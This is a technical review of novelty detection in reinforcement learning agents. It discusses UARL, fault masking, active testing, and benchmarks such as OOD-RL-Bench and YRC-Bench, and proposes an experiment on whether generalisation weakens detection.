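UARL measures novelty by ensemble disagreement, which is the variance of its critics' estimates for the same state and action. It usually uses only two critics. If they estimate 100 and 104, the variance is 4.

The critics learn from two sets of recordings. The *nominal* data come from settings inside the current range, and the *repulsive* data from settings just outside it. Each critic minimises

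L = mean of (Q − y)² over nominal data + λ · mean of exp(−(Q − y)² / 2δ²) over repulsive data

where y is the usual target. The first term trains the critic to be right about familiar settings. The second is largest when the critic matches its target, so it trains the critic to be wrong about the settings outside. With δ = 0.01, the value Danesh and colleagues chose, the exponential is 1 for a perfect match, 0.61 for an error of 0.01 and almost zero for an error of 0.05. They adjust λ to keep the second term at about a tenth of the total loss.

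This loss doesn't compare the critics with each other, so two critics that overshoot their targets by the same amount would satisfy the second term and still agree perfectly. The critics will probably diverge because they start from different random weights, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

Training then proceeds in a loop.

1. An existing controller collects recordings in the original simulator and in a slightly randomised one.
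2. The policy and critics train on these two sets, as nominal and repulsive data.
3. The program computes the critics' variance on a small set of recordings from the target environment. UARL uses these recordings only for this check, never for training.
4. If the variance is above a threshold, the repulsive data join the nominal data, the range widens, and the program collects new repulsive data from beyond the new edge. Training resumes, and step 3 follows again.
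5. Once the variance falls below the threshold, the policy is ready to deploy.

Each pass trains the critics to be right about one band of settings where earlier training had pushed them to be wrong. The loop deliberately removes the novelty signal for that band and tries to recreate it further out. If the variance never falls far enough, Danesh and colleagues recommend stopping to reconsider either the randomisation or the target recordings.

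### The ant and its competitors

The main detection test used Ant, a simulated four-legged body. The familiar range began at its normal mass and widened to 5 times and then 10 times that mass. At each stage, the researchers recorded the critics' variance over 100 runs with familiar masses and compared it with the variance for unfamiliar ones. Their threshold is meant to lie above 95% of familiar variances. (One passage puts it at the 5th percentile, which would flag nearly every familiar run and is presumably a slip.)

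UARL, built on an algorithm called AWAC, kept the familiar and novel masses apart at all three stages. The competing methods did not:

- EDAC, which trains critics to differ by making their gradients point in different directions, separated the masses well after one widening but rarely after two.
- DARL, which bases its uncertainty on distance from the training data, did well only before any widening.
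- PBRL and RORL, which penalise unfamiliar actions to make the policy robust, failed to separate familiar from novel masses.

EDAC became worse at detecting novel situations as its training range grew, which looks like the suspected trade-off, but the test may also have become harder. The published schedule of masses is 1, 5, 10, 15, so the next mass outside the training range is first 5 times the heaviest mass inside it, then 2 times, then only 1.5 times. A detector could lose accuracy as these ratios shrink without becoming less sensitive.

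RORL also smooths its value estimates, so that similar inputs get similar values. This might make the critics agree more on slightly unfamiliar bodies, as an invariance loss would. But PBRL failed without that smoothing, so smoothing can't be the whole explanation.

There are good reasons to be cautious about UARL's lead. Danesh and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, without extra tuning for these tasks, and several of those methods were designed for high returns rather than detection. UARL's critics also train on examples from just outside the range, an advantage similar to the one outlier exposure gives image classifiers. UARL varies one parameter at a time, and the tests change that same parameter, so an ensemble trained to disagree about heavy ants may not detect a broken leg.

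A further experiment shows how comparing detection methods can mislead when they were trained on different data. Danesh and colleagues trained UARL on a running figure with floor friction of 0.5 and used friction of 0.6 for the repulsive data. When they suddenly raised the friction to 0.8 during test runs, UARL's variance rose sharply, while that of three other methods, H2O, VGDF and RLPD, stayed within its familiar range. Those three had trained on recordings with friction of 0.8, so the new floor was in-distribution for them and their variance should not have risen, although Danesh and colleagues count this as a failure to detect the change. The three methods also lost less return on the new floor than UARL did.

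### Extra weight on a real robot

Danesh and colleagues then applied the method to ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. They trained it in 4,096 simulations at once, at first varying the mass of its body by up to 1 kg either way. They had ten recordings of the real robot running under a safe default controller. The critics' variance on these recordings exceeded the threshold, so the check rejected the policy. After they widened the range to 3 kg either way and trained further, the variance fell below the threshold. The simulator's default range is 5 kg either way.

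They treated floor friction in the same way, widening its range until the policy passed. The robot then walked for 60 seconds at a time on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, and also carried a 3 kg payload. It completed every trial without a fall or an overloaded motor.

These trials are good evidence that the final policy works, but weaker evidence that the alarm does. The payload was at the edge of the training range, so it wasn't novel. Danesh and colleagues also don't report trying the rejected policy on the robot, so we don't know whether it would have fallen over or walked well.

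The simulated ANYmal provides a more direct comparison, because the researchers trained it using PPO both with and without UARL's extra term. Both versions earned almost the same return. When the added mass or the floor's friction went outside the final range, the version with the extra term clearly separated familiar from novel runs, while the plain version's variances for the two overlapped heavily. Here, the extra term improved detection without visibly reducing performance, but the returns came from familiar settings, where outlier exposure did not visibly harm classifiers either.

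Another result supports using the critics' disagreement to decide when to deploy. As the range of masses for the ant widened over three stages, the critics' variance on the target recordings fell and the return in the target environment rose. But both trends come from widening the range, so the result doesn't show that the variance would be high for a policy that was failing for an unrelated reason.

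### Does every change open a gap?

Danesh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to trust the critics. They claim that any change in the settings changes the true values by at least a certain amount, which the ensemble will then detect. For a fixed policy, with φ′ for the new settings, the claim is

max |Q_φ′ − Q_φ| ≥ γ (L_R + L_T · K) / (1 + γ) · |φ′ − φ|

L_R limits how fast the reward can change with the state and action. L_T limits how fast the next state can change with the settings, and K limits how fast Q_φ′ can change.

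The proof in their appendix does not establish this. It correctly shows that (1 + γ) times the gap on the left is at least as large as the effect of the new settings on a single update of the critic. A separate lemma shows that this effect is *at most* γ(L_R + L_T · K)|φ′ − φ|. The proof then treats that upper limit as a lower limit. This is like concluding that a bag weighs at least 2 kg because it weighs at least as much as the book inside it, and the book weighs at most 2 kg.

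A setting that doesn't affect reward shows that the claim itself is false. Suppose a robot's reward at each step equals its speed a, between 0 and 1, and its policy always drives at 0.5. The setting φ is the brightness of a lamp, which appears in the robot's observations but has no effect on its speed. With γ = 0.9,

Q(s, a) = a + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + … = a + 4.5

whatever the brightness. L_R, L_T and K are all 1 here, so a change of 1 in brightness should open a gap of at least 0.9 × 2 / 1.9, or about 0.95. The actual gap is zero.

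The argument could work with the added assumption that the change affects values by some minimum amount. That would exclude the lamp and every other change that doesn't affect the reward. Bisimulation has the same limit, as the balloon example showed. Failing to detect the lamp is harmless, but the critics would be no more likely to detect damage that the reward leaves out, such as scraped shelves.

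Even when the true values do change, the critics need not disagree. Danesh and colleagues show that their mean squared error splits into two parts:

error = variance + (mean estimate − true value)²

If both critics estimate 100 and the true value has dropped to 40, the squared error is 3,600 but the variance between the critics is zero. The paper acknowledges that low variance doesn't prove that a situation is familiar, because critics may agree by coincidence in situations they weren't trained on. The case for UARL therefore depends on its experimental results.

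### When good control hides a fault

Training over a wide range of conditions can also affect an alarm that doesn't use the agent's network. A policy that has learned to cope with many floors and payloads may correct for a fault so well that the robot's movements stay normal. Control engineers have studied this effect, called fault masking, for decades.

Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops*, showed that feedback control can hide a fault, using a simulated hovercraft that had to pass through five points. They recorded the commands to its two motors on a normal run, then cut the left motor's thrust by 20% and replayed the same commands. The hovercraft missed its points, and the fault was obvious by the second one. With feedback switched on, the controller adjusted the commands as the craft drifted, and it reached the points despite the weakened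 motor, so anyone who watched only its path could have missed the fault.

A controller that compensates for a fault can make the fault harder to detect from the output alone. Suppose a machine's output is y = u + f, where u is the command and f is the fault, and its controller tries to hold y at zero by setting u = −9y. Then y = f/10, so a fault of 1 moves the output by only 0.1, instead of the 1 it would without feedback, and shifts the command to −0.9. A detector that measures only the output receives a tenth of the original signal, while one that also has the command can recover the whole fault by computing y − u = 1.

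Experiments in control engineering support this. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback generally weakens the effect of a fault and makes it harder to detect. In its helicopter experiment, the detectors had access to the controller's commands as well as the sensors and found all three faults.

Pandita, Bokor and Balas (2011), in *Performance Metrics for Fault Detection and Isolation Filters*, even found a case where feedback slightly improved fault estimation. They simulated a small-scale airliner with a fault in its elevator, the surface that controls pitch. The controller compensated, and the aircraft kept following its pitch commands. The detector used the elevator commands and four sensor readings. They attribute the improvement to a robust controller making the aircraft's behaviour vary less when the engineers' model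 of it is wrong, which leaves the detector with less unexplained variation.

So good control need not prevent detection, but the two can interact. In *An Integrated Approach to Controls and Diagnostics*, Nett, Jacobson and Miller (1988) proposed designing them together, using a controller with an extra output for signalling faults. They describe "inherent tradeoffs" in such systems and give special attention to uncertainty and the interaction between control and diagnosis.

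Stoustrup, Grimble and Niemann (1997), in *Design of Integrated Systems for the Control and Detection of Actuator/Sensor Faults*, worked out when the interaction between controller and detector matters. If engineers have a good model of the machine, they can design the two separately without making either worse, because the detector can subtract the effect of the commands exactly, as in the calculation of y − u. If the model is uncertain and the detector must still perform well, the best detector depends on the controller, and engineers have to balance control performance, false alarms, detection quality and the harm from undetected faults.

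Suppose the simple machine's true output is 1.2 times u + f, but the detector still computes y − u. There is no fault, and the controller's target output is 1. With the strong controller, u = 9(1 − y), the output settles at about 0.92 and the detector reports a fault of 0.15. With a weaker one, u = 1 − y, the output settles at about 0.55 and the detector reports a fault of 0.09. The same model error produces a different false reading under each controller, so no single threshold suits both.

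Engineers randomise a simulator because they don't know the real settings, so an agent trained with domain randomisation is usually in the uncertain case. The mathematics of Stoustrup and colleagues applies to linear models, not neural policies, so it is only a guide. It suggests giving the detector the agent's commands as well as its observations, and retesting the detector whenever the policy changes. For example, a warehouse robot with a weak left motor may still drive straight, but the commands to that motor will be unusually high.

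### Agents that run experiments

A change can also go undetected if the agent's policy never brings it into contact with the change. In the MiniGrid test with the disabled goal, an agent could not have discovered that the goal no longer worked without reaching it. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) gives this as its main argument for active testing, in which an agent chooses actions to find out whether something has changed.

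Their opening example combines this problem with the worn brakes problem. An agent has learned to land an aircraft in many crosswinds, and then an engine fails. Because crosswinds varied in training but engines never failed, the agent may treat the failure as a strong wind and send more fuel to the engines, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might yaw the aircraft from side to side and conclude from its poor response that an engine had failed.

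Sontakke and colleagues distinguish properties of the world that varied in training from those that stayed constant. A robot that trained with cubes of many masses should treat another mass as familiar, but should detect a broken motor, because its motors always worked in training. UARL, by contrast, treats a mass outside the training range as novel.

1. The agent forms a representation of the new environment and picks out the training environments whose representations are closest. If it has failed to lift a cube, these are the ones with heavy cubes.
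2. It searches for a sequence of actions that splits the new environment and the selected training environments into two well-separated groups according to what happens.
3. If the new environment ends up in a group of its own, the agent classifies it as novel.

The search in the second step maximises

smallest distance between the groups − largest distance within group 1 − largest distance within group 2

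Suppose three heavy cubes rose by 2, 3 and 4 cm when the robot tried to lift them in training, and the new cube rises by 3 cm. No split of these results scores above zero, so lifting doesn't distinguish the new environment. If the robot swings its empty arm, the arm travels 30 cm in all three training environments and 18 cm in the new one, and that split scores 12. The swing reveals a weak motor because the cube's mass doesn't affect the result.

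The agents discovered experiments for testing their environments. They tested gravity by letting themselves fall, so that their own mass would not affect the result, and tested for wind by using their bodies as sails. *GalilAI*, the project's web page, shows agents doing handstands to test their mass, which avoids the horizontal movement that friction would affect. In another task, a robot hand learned to push a block just hard enough to move a light one but not a heavy one.

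Sontakke and colleagues ran each combination of settings with ten random seeds. Detection was good for large changes and often poor for small ones. A simulated three-fingered robot detected every change in how often it received sensor readings, with no false alarms, but it detected changes in its motor damping only when they were large enough. Two of the simulated walking bodies often missed a change to 0.8 or 1.2 times their normal mass. Changes in gravity were the hardest to detect, and the method had limited success near the normal value of 9.8 m/s². The comparison method, which trained an ensemble of networks to model each environment and measured how much the models differed, was less accurate or raised more false alarms.

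These results are evidence against a strict trade-off between generalising and detecting novelty. The agents learned to ignore the properties that had varied in training and could still detect changes in other properties, as long as they could choose their own actions. Sontakke and colleagues did not compare training ranges, so the experiments don't show whether a wider range would have made detection harder.

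Unlike a passive alarm, active testing also requires the agent to try many sequences of actions in the new environment and repeat them in the training environments for comparison. This is easy in a simulator, but a robot that tests an unfamiliar floor by throwing itself forward may cause the damage that the alarm was meant to prevent.

Control engineers use a gentler version. *Active fault detection*, a summary of research in that field, describes adding a test signal to the system, periodically or at critical moments, to expose faults that would stay hidden in normal operation. A warehouse robot could do something similar by braking briefly in an empty aisle before each shift, using a fixed command that its policy cannot adjust. A long stopping distance would reveal a problem, and repeating the test with the wheels spinning off the ground could help show whether the brakes or the floor caused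 it.

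## Benchmarks for novelty detection and asking for help

The experiments so far are hard to compare because they used different environments, changes and detectors. To reveal a trade-off between generalising and detecting novelty, a common benchmark would need to include agents trained in different ways, and to measure separately how well each agent performs after a change and how well a detector picks up the change. Several benchmarks do part of this, but most compare detectors on agents that were all trained in the same way.

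### Nine faults in a lunar lander

In OOD-RL-Bench (July 2026), Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a single agent. The agent flies LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently on a pad. At each step it receives eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rate of rotation and whether each leg is touching the ground), then fires one of three engines or none. It learned Q-values with DQN, a standard algorithm, and lands reliably.

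The detectors learned from 30 normal flights. Each of nine faults then appeared in 20 test flights. These flights lasted at most 500 steps, and the fault began at step 166. Five of the faults alter recordings of normal flights. The other four act on the live simulation, so the agent responds to them.

A detector's score can rise during a flight even when nothing is wrong, for example because a touchdown is harder to predict than a descent. Suppose a detector always scores 1 in the air and 2 near the ground, and a fault begins just as the craft nears the ground. Comparing the scores after the fault with earlier scores from the same flight gives an AUROC of 1, although the detector hasn't responded to the fault. *Matched-time AUROC* compares each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a normal flight that started from the same random seed. In this example both scores are 2,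 so the AUROC is 0.5.

The correction lowered the AUROC of one detector, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories move apart, from 0.90 to 0.54. On flights with no fault, this detector separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81.

The benchmark also records the *detection delay*, the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm. If the detector raises no alarm, the benchmark records a delay of 334 steps, which is the rest of the flight.

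Three detectors each performed best on at least one fault. One summarises the most recent readings with simple statistics, and another estimates how common the current state was in normal flights. The third, PEDM, uses several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action.

| Fault | Best detector | Matched-time AUROC | Its mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Recent statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
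| Readings drop to zero at random | Recent statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Some readings in the wrong order | Recent statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden jump in the readings | State density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Engine control sticks | State density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Every movement too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements gradually become too large | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
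| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

The last two faults were the hardest to detect. One delays each reading by up to ten steps but doesn't otherwise change it. The last fault resembles a warehouse floor that is slippery only when the robot brakes, and PEDM didn't raise an alarm for it in any of the 20 flights. PEDM's threshold was very strict, the highest score from a set of normal flights, but a lower one would not have helped much because catching 95% of the faulty steps would have meant also flagging 88% of the normal ones.

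The strict threshold does explain the long delay when every movement was too large. PEDM separated those flights well but took almost 300 steps to raise an alarm. The detector based on recent statistics had a slightly lower AUROC (0.899) but took 27 steps.

Results also depend on how severe a fault the researchers choose. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when each movement was 15% too large and 0.93 when it was 2.2 times its normal size.

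OOD-RL-Bench varies the fault and the detector but uses only one policy, so it can't show a trade-off between generalisation and novelty detection. Replacing the policy with one trained to generalise would test only part of the question, because none of the eight detectors uses the policy's representation. An invariance loss could affect them only by changing how the agent flies.

That could still matter for the stuck engine control. The state-density detector detected this fault because the craft soon drifted into unfamiliar states. An agent that compensated better might have stayed in familiar states, which would weaken the signal, as in the fault-masking experiments.

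The benchmark's metrics also don't include the agent's return under each fault, so they don't separate harmless faults from harmful ones. The five faults in recordings have no such return, because the agent was flying normally when the researchers recorded it. An agent that actually steered by late readings might crash, which might make the fault much easier to detect.

### Noise that lasts

A smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors in one image after another. Most earlier tests for RL detectors used noise that was independent from step to step, or a lasting change such as different gravity. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore built scenarios in which the noise at each step depends on earlier noise:

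Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Yₜ is the error at step t, εₜ is a fresh random error, and φ sets how much of the previous error remains. The paper's illustration uses φ = 0.95. A second version carries the error over from two steps back. Agents train with independent noise (φ = 0), and the noise becomes correlated at a random moment in a test run. In some scenarios the noise affects only the agent's observations, and in others it disturbs the state of the world. The simplest scenario contains only noise.

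Nasvytis and colleagues intend the noise to keep its overall size, so that a detector has to detect the change in pattern. In the formula above, this means ε must shrink when φ rises. If ε stayed the same, the noise would eventually grow to about 3.2 times its original size, and a detector could detect that growth instead.

In the noise-only scenario, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.51 for one-step correlation and 0.50 for two-step correlation, which is no better than guessing. DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues proposed, scored 0.89 and 0.83. It computes hundreds of statistics from the last ten readings and uses random decision trees to measure how unusual they are. On more familiar kinds of fault, DEXTER generally did better when the fault was minor and PEDM when it was severe. A severe fault shows up in a single step, but DEXTER needs a full window of readings.

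Later work found that most of those statistics were unnecessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) kept only two numbers per window, the mean of the readings and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the others. The detector equalled or beat DEXTER in 7 of 12 tests with noisy observations, and beat it in 10 of 12 with disturbed states. It trained in about 2 seconds, while DEXTER took 20 minutes.

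Aljaafari and colleagues don't explain why two numbers that don't measure correlation can be used to detect it. Part of the reason is probably that independent errors partly cancel when averaged, while correlated errors cancel much less. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of ten independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.32. For correlated errors of the same size, with φ = 0.95, it is 0.92. The mean of a window therefore varies almost three times as much when the noise is correlated.

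Nasvytis and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of three noise levels in these scenarios. Agents trained in stronger noise have more to ignore, which might make novelty harder to detect, but in CartPole, DEXTER's AUROC for one-step correlation in the observations rose from 0.81 with light noise to 0.93 with strong noise. Stronger noise also makes the change in its pattern larger and easier to detect, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

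### A better detector for the wrong reason

A large prediction error can mean that something is wrong, or just that the step was hard to predict. In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues tried to separate the two with an idea from physics. They trained one model to predict the next state and another to work backwards from the next state to the present one, then compared them:

i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

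Here q_f and q_r are the probability densities that the forward and backward models assign to the step. If a step is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out. Their detector, ACTI, measures how far i is from its usual value at that point in a run and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

They compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments, from LunarLander to a walking humanoid. ACTI had the highest average matched-time AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. A version of ACTI without the backward model did about as well. The 0.002 difference in AUROC was not statistically significant, and the simpler version raised its alarms about two steps sooner. In tests at medium severity, averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC, and allowing for the point in the run added 0.009. Including the agent's action added 0.010 across all severities.

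A comparison of training methods could go wrong in a similar way. For example, if agents trained with augmentation also trained for longer, researchers might blame invariance for an effect of the extra training.

Mittag and colleagues also showed how much the scoring method matters. They labelled the later part of normal runs as faulty, although nothing had changed. Without matched times, 8 of the 15 detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, appeared to detect the imaginary fault. In an early trial with a single policy and no matched times, including the action seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09, nine times the gain in the full study.

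Detection delay can mislead too, because any alarm after the fault begins counts, even if the fault didn't cause it. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps, roughly the false-alarm rate in this study, would have a mean delay of 19 steps, shorter than that of ten of the detectors. ACTI's mean delay was 11 steps. Real detectors tend to raise false alarms in clusters with long gaps between them, so a slow detector may still be far more informative than a random alarm, but the delay alone doesn't show whether it is.

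ACTI's high average doesn't mean it can detect the faults that were hardest in July. Before testing detectors, Mittag and colleagues checked whether each fault's effect on the data grew reliably with its severity setting and whether the fault occurred often enough. Late readings and changed action effects each failed these checks in four of the six environments, so the main results exclude them. In LunarLander, where late readings passed, ACTI's AUROC for them was only about 0.68.

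The study used ten policies per environment and treated each policy, rather than each run, as one independent observation. That is the right design for comparing training methods, but the ten policies for each environment shared a training method and differed only in random seed.

### Detection and performance together

SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, scored agents on both noticing unannounced changes and continuing to perform well. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes one of its test environments, the board game Monopoly. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three simple computer players. At some point the evaluators changed the game, for instance by raising rents or moving properties around the board, and kept the change for the remaining games.

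The two main scores were novelty detection accuracy (NDA) and novelty reaction performance (NRP):

NDA = trials with a correct detection and no earlier false alarm / all trials

NRP = agent's win rate after the change / baseline player's win rate before it

Even a low rate of false alarms can reduce NDA considerably. Suppose a detector always catches the change but has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each normal game. If the change comes in game 50, the detector has a 61% chance of getting through the first 49 games without a false alarm, so its expected NDA is 61%.

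NRP doesn't measure how much the change hurt the agent. If an agent's win rate drops from 76% to 38%, and the baseline player won 25% of games before the change, the agent's NRP is 1.52. A strong agent can therefore score well even if its win rate halves. Comparing an agent's win rate before and after the change would better measure how well it coped.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report win rates, which allow that comparison. Their agent won 76.5% of games before any change, and the next best team's agent won 63.6%.

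| Change to the game | Difficulty | Detected (NDA) | Best rival's NDA | Games won afterwards | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of property or action | Easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| | Medium | 47% | 20% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| | Hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| New values, such as rents | Easy | 90% | 80% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| | Medium | 90% | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
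| | Hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| New layout or colour groups | Easy | 52% | 3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| | Medium | 32% | 13% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| | Hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

Detection rates were often a poor guide to performance. With hard changes to the kinds of property or action, the agent detected twice as many of them as its best rival but won fewer games. With hard changes to the layout, it detected only 32% of them but won more often than before the change.

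This isn't evidence of a trade-off, because the rows differ in which change was made to the game, not in how the agent was trained. The best rival at detection may also be a different team from the best rival at winning. The agent didn't use reinforcement learning either. It looks one move ahead and values the resulting position with a formula based on current rents, dice probabilities and similar quantities. When it detects that one of these has changed, it updates the formula, so detection directly helps it keep winning.

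A later exercise in the programme shows how a benchmark can confuse detecting a novelty with coping with it. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that controls a simulated fighter jet and has to destroy an ammunition store while avoiding missiles. The novelty is a longer missile range. The agent scores 1 for destroying the target without losses, 0.5 for aborting safely and 0 for failing. Chadwick and colleagues treat either of the first two results as a sign that the agent detected the novelty. An agent whose usual route happened to stay outside the new range would get full credit for detection without detecting anything. This scoring therefore can't identify an agent that copes with a change but doesn't signal it. Chadwick and colleagues plan to add the programme's separate scores for detection and performance.

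*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) offers a set of changes that would suit a better test. It alters MiniGrid partway through training and measures how the agent adapts. In one example, the yellow key stops working and the agent has to learn to use the blue one. The agent's return drops and then recovers. The return immediately after the change reflects how well the old policy generalises, and the recovery reflects new learning.

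Balloch and colleagues sort changes by how they affect the length of the best solution. A *barrier* increases it, a *shortcut* reduces it and a *delta* leaves it the same. One of their changes can either lock or unlock a door. Locking it makes an agent that never fetches a key fail, while an agent that still fetches the key after the door is unlocked does as well as before. A detector's responses to these two changes could show whether it distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. Another of their changes, which makes lava safe, could go undetected because the agent has learned to avoid lava.

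### The price of help

YRC-Bench, from *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), scores an alarm by how much it improves the agent's results. The benchmark pairs an agent, the novice, with an expert that can take over its controls. The novice has mastered its training tasks but faces harder or altered ones, such as larger mazes or blocks in new colours. At every step, a rule decides which of the two acts. Trinh and colleagues had used a similar setup for the moved coin, and YRC-Bench extends it to 19 environments, including grid worlds, Procgen games and simulated robot arms that follow written instructions.

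Help has a price. On each step where the expert acts, the reward becomes

r = R(s, a) − αR̄

R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the penalty for using the expert. At α = 1, letting the expert do everything earns a total return of about zero. Because users will value an expert's time differently, the benchmark's score is the area under the curve of return against α, which amounts to an average over penalties.

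Suppose the expert earns 10 in a run of 100 steps, so R̄ is 0.1. A novice that always asks for help earns 10 − 10α, which averages 5 over all values of α from 0 to 1. A novice that never asks and earns 4 averages 4. If the novice asks on 20 well-chosen steps and earns 9 before the deduction for asking, it keeps 9 − 2α, which averages 8.

Someone has to set the alarm's threshold without access to the new tasks or the expert. Danesh and colleagues use the training tasks to simulate both. They train a weaker novice on only a few of those tasks, have the original novice act as the expert, and choose the threshold that works best for this pair. The method requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks, and the published comparison leaves out environments where the researchers could not build a suitable weak novice.

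Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 rules for when to ask for help. No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, much as it had with the moved coin. Alarms based on the novice's logits or action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, the reverse of the moved-coin result. They suggest that the simpler alarms are often good enough when a shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour rather than the look of its surroundings.

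Two experiments gave the alarms an unfair advantage to find out what was limiting them. Choosing the threshold on the real test tasks made little difference in most environments. Using RL to train the rule itself on those tasks, with the real expert, brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. A single score with a threshold is evidently too simple a rule in many environments, even with the right threshold.

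The rules trained with RL also did better in 15 environments when their input included raw observations rather than only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone doesn't acquire useful, easily accessible information about its own uncertainty. This fits the suspicion that an agent's representation lacks the information an alarm needs. But these rules, like the alarms that Trinh and colleagues trained on the moved coin, learned to recognise when asking for help is worthwhile rather than when a situation is new.

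YRC-Bench varies the alarm and the environment, not how the novice is trained. Researchers could substitute novices trained with augmentation, but the overall score alone would not reveal a trade-off. In the example above, a novice that earned 8.5 on its own would beat the score of 8 without any alarm, so better generalisation could raise the overall score even if the alarm got worse. The benchmark already includes a novice that never asks for help, and subtracting its score would show how much the alarm contributes. Even that difference would tend to shrink as the novice improved, because the expert would have less to add.

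## How the trade-off could be measured

A literature search in early December 2026 found no study that trains RL agents with different generalisation methods and then compares how well novelty detectors work with each agent. In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) called the possible trade-off the "generalization-detection dilemma" and left it open. In their example, a car whose only goal is to reach its destination has learned to ignore the landscape, and so might ignore the first signs of a forest fire. They conjecture that an agent can cope with a new situation and still report it.

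### Studies that come close

The nearest thing to a direct test is in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2021). Their agent, Muesli, learns a value function and a model that predicts future rewards and values. It can therefore estimate the value of one situation in several ways, by imagining k steps ahead and applying the value function v̂ to the imagined state ŝₖ:

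vₖ = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r̂ₖ + γᵏ v̂(ŝₖ)

The novelty signal is the standard deviation of the six estimates from k = 0 to k = 5. If all six estimates are 8, the signal is zero. If they are 8, 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1, it is 2.5.

Filos and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels in five Procgen games, with three random seeds each. The signal was always low on the training levels and higher on unseen ones. With more training levels, the return on unseen levels rose and the signal there fell. An alarm based on the signal would therefore have gone off less often on unseen levels as the agents generalised better. A designer may want that on levels that the agents play well. The experiment included no harmful change, such as a moved coin, that a good alarm should still have caught.

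Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) measured return and novelty detection together in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* and described a trade-off between them. (Charpentier also led the separate paper on the bi-Lipschitz constraint.) They gave a DQN agent four ways of estimating its own uncertainty and tested it in CartPole, LunarLander and a third simple task. Two methods that relate a state's representation to familiar ones were very good at detecting observations of pure noise, though pure noise is far easier to notice than red tape. Ensembles and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, were poor at it. All the agents shared an encoder architecture and differed in how they estimated uncertainty, so the experiment compares detectors more than ways of generalising.

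A robot that learned from demonstrations shows that one loss can both discard information and supply an alarm. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, trained a navigation policy to maximise

I(A; Z) − β · I(Z; O)

where I measures shared information. The first term rewards the representation Z for containing what the policy needs to choose the action A, and the second penalises it for containing anything else about the observation O. Training also pulls Z towards a standard bell curve, and the distance from that curve serves as the novelty score. With a recovery routine attached, the robot completed a 300-metre route without human help. Wang and colleagues compared this alarm with detectors outside the policy. They would have needed the same detector on a policy trained without the penalty to find out whether the penalty helped or hurt.

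### Agents that differ in one respect

What follows is a proposal. It combines parts of existing studies, and nobody has run it as a whole.

The experiment needs eight groups of agents. One trains on reward alone, and each of the others adds one method: strong augmentation, bisimulation, contrastive learning, prediction of future representations, inverse dynamics, pixel reconstruction or domain randomisation. The bisimulation group could use a current method from *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), which trains the representation to predict the present reward and the next representation. All groups share the same architecture, RL algorithm, task and other conditions, much as the 56 ResNets shared an architecture and a set of photographs.

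Augmentation already built into a training method can spoil this comparison. Almuzairee and colleagues apply random shifts to every agent, including those they count as unaugmented, and the usual version of SPR also jitters colours. Either all groups or none should get the shifts, and only the augmentation group should get the colour jitter.

The groups also have to be equally good at the task they trained on. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) shows how much their performance can differ. It used RL to fine-tune a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. The policy never improved on its starting performance when it trained on altered images, but when only the critic trained on them, success on familiar and unfamiliar tests held steady or improved. If a detector worked badly on the first of these policies, the reason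 might only be that the policy was bad at its task.

Researchers should save copies of each agent throughout training and compare copies with the same training return, say 900 out of 1,000. These copies may have trained for different lengths of time, and longer training alone made Sedlmeier and colleagues' CoinRun policies worse at signalling novelty. A second comparison at equal numbers of training steps would show whether training time explains the result.

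Agents trained with domain randomisation can't be matched completely with the other groups, because the method changes the training set. The main tests should therefore use only changes that no group encountered in training. Changes inside the randomised range, like the wet concrete, belong in a separate test. If the randomised agent doesn't flag a change there, the result should be scored as coverage by its training rather than as a missed detection.

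### Which changes count as harmful

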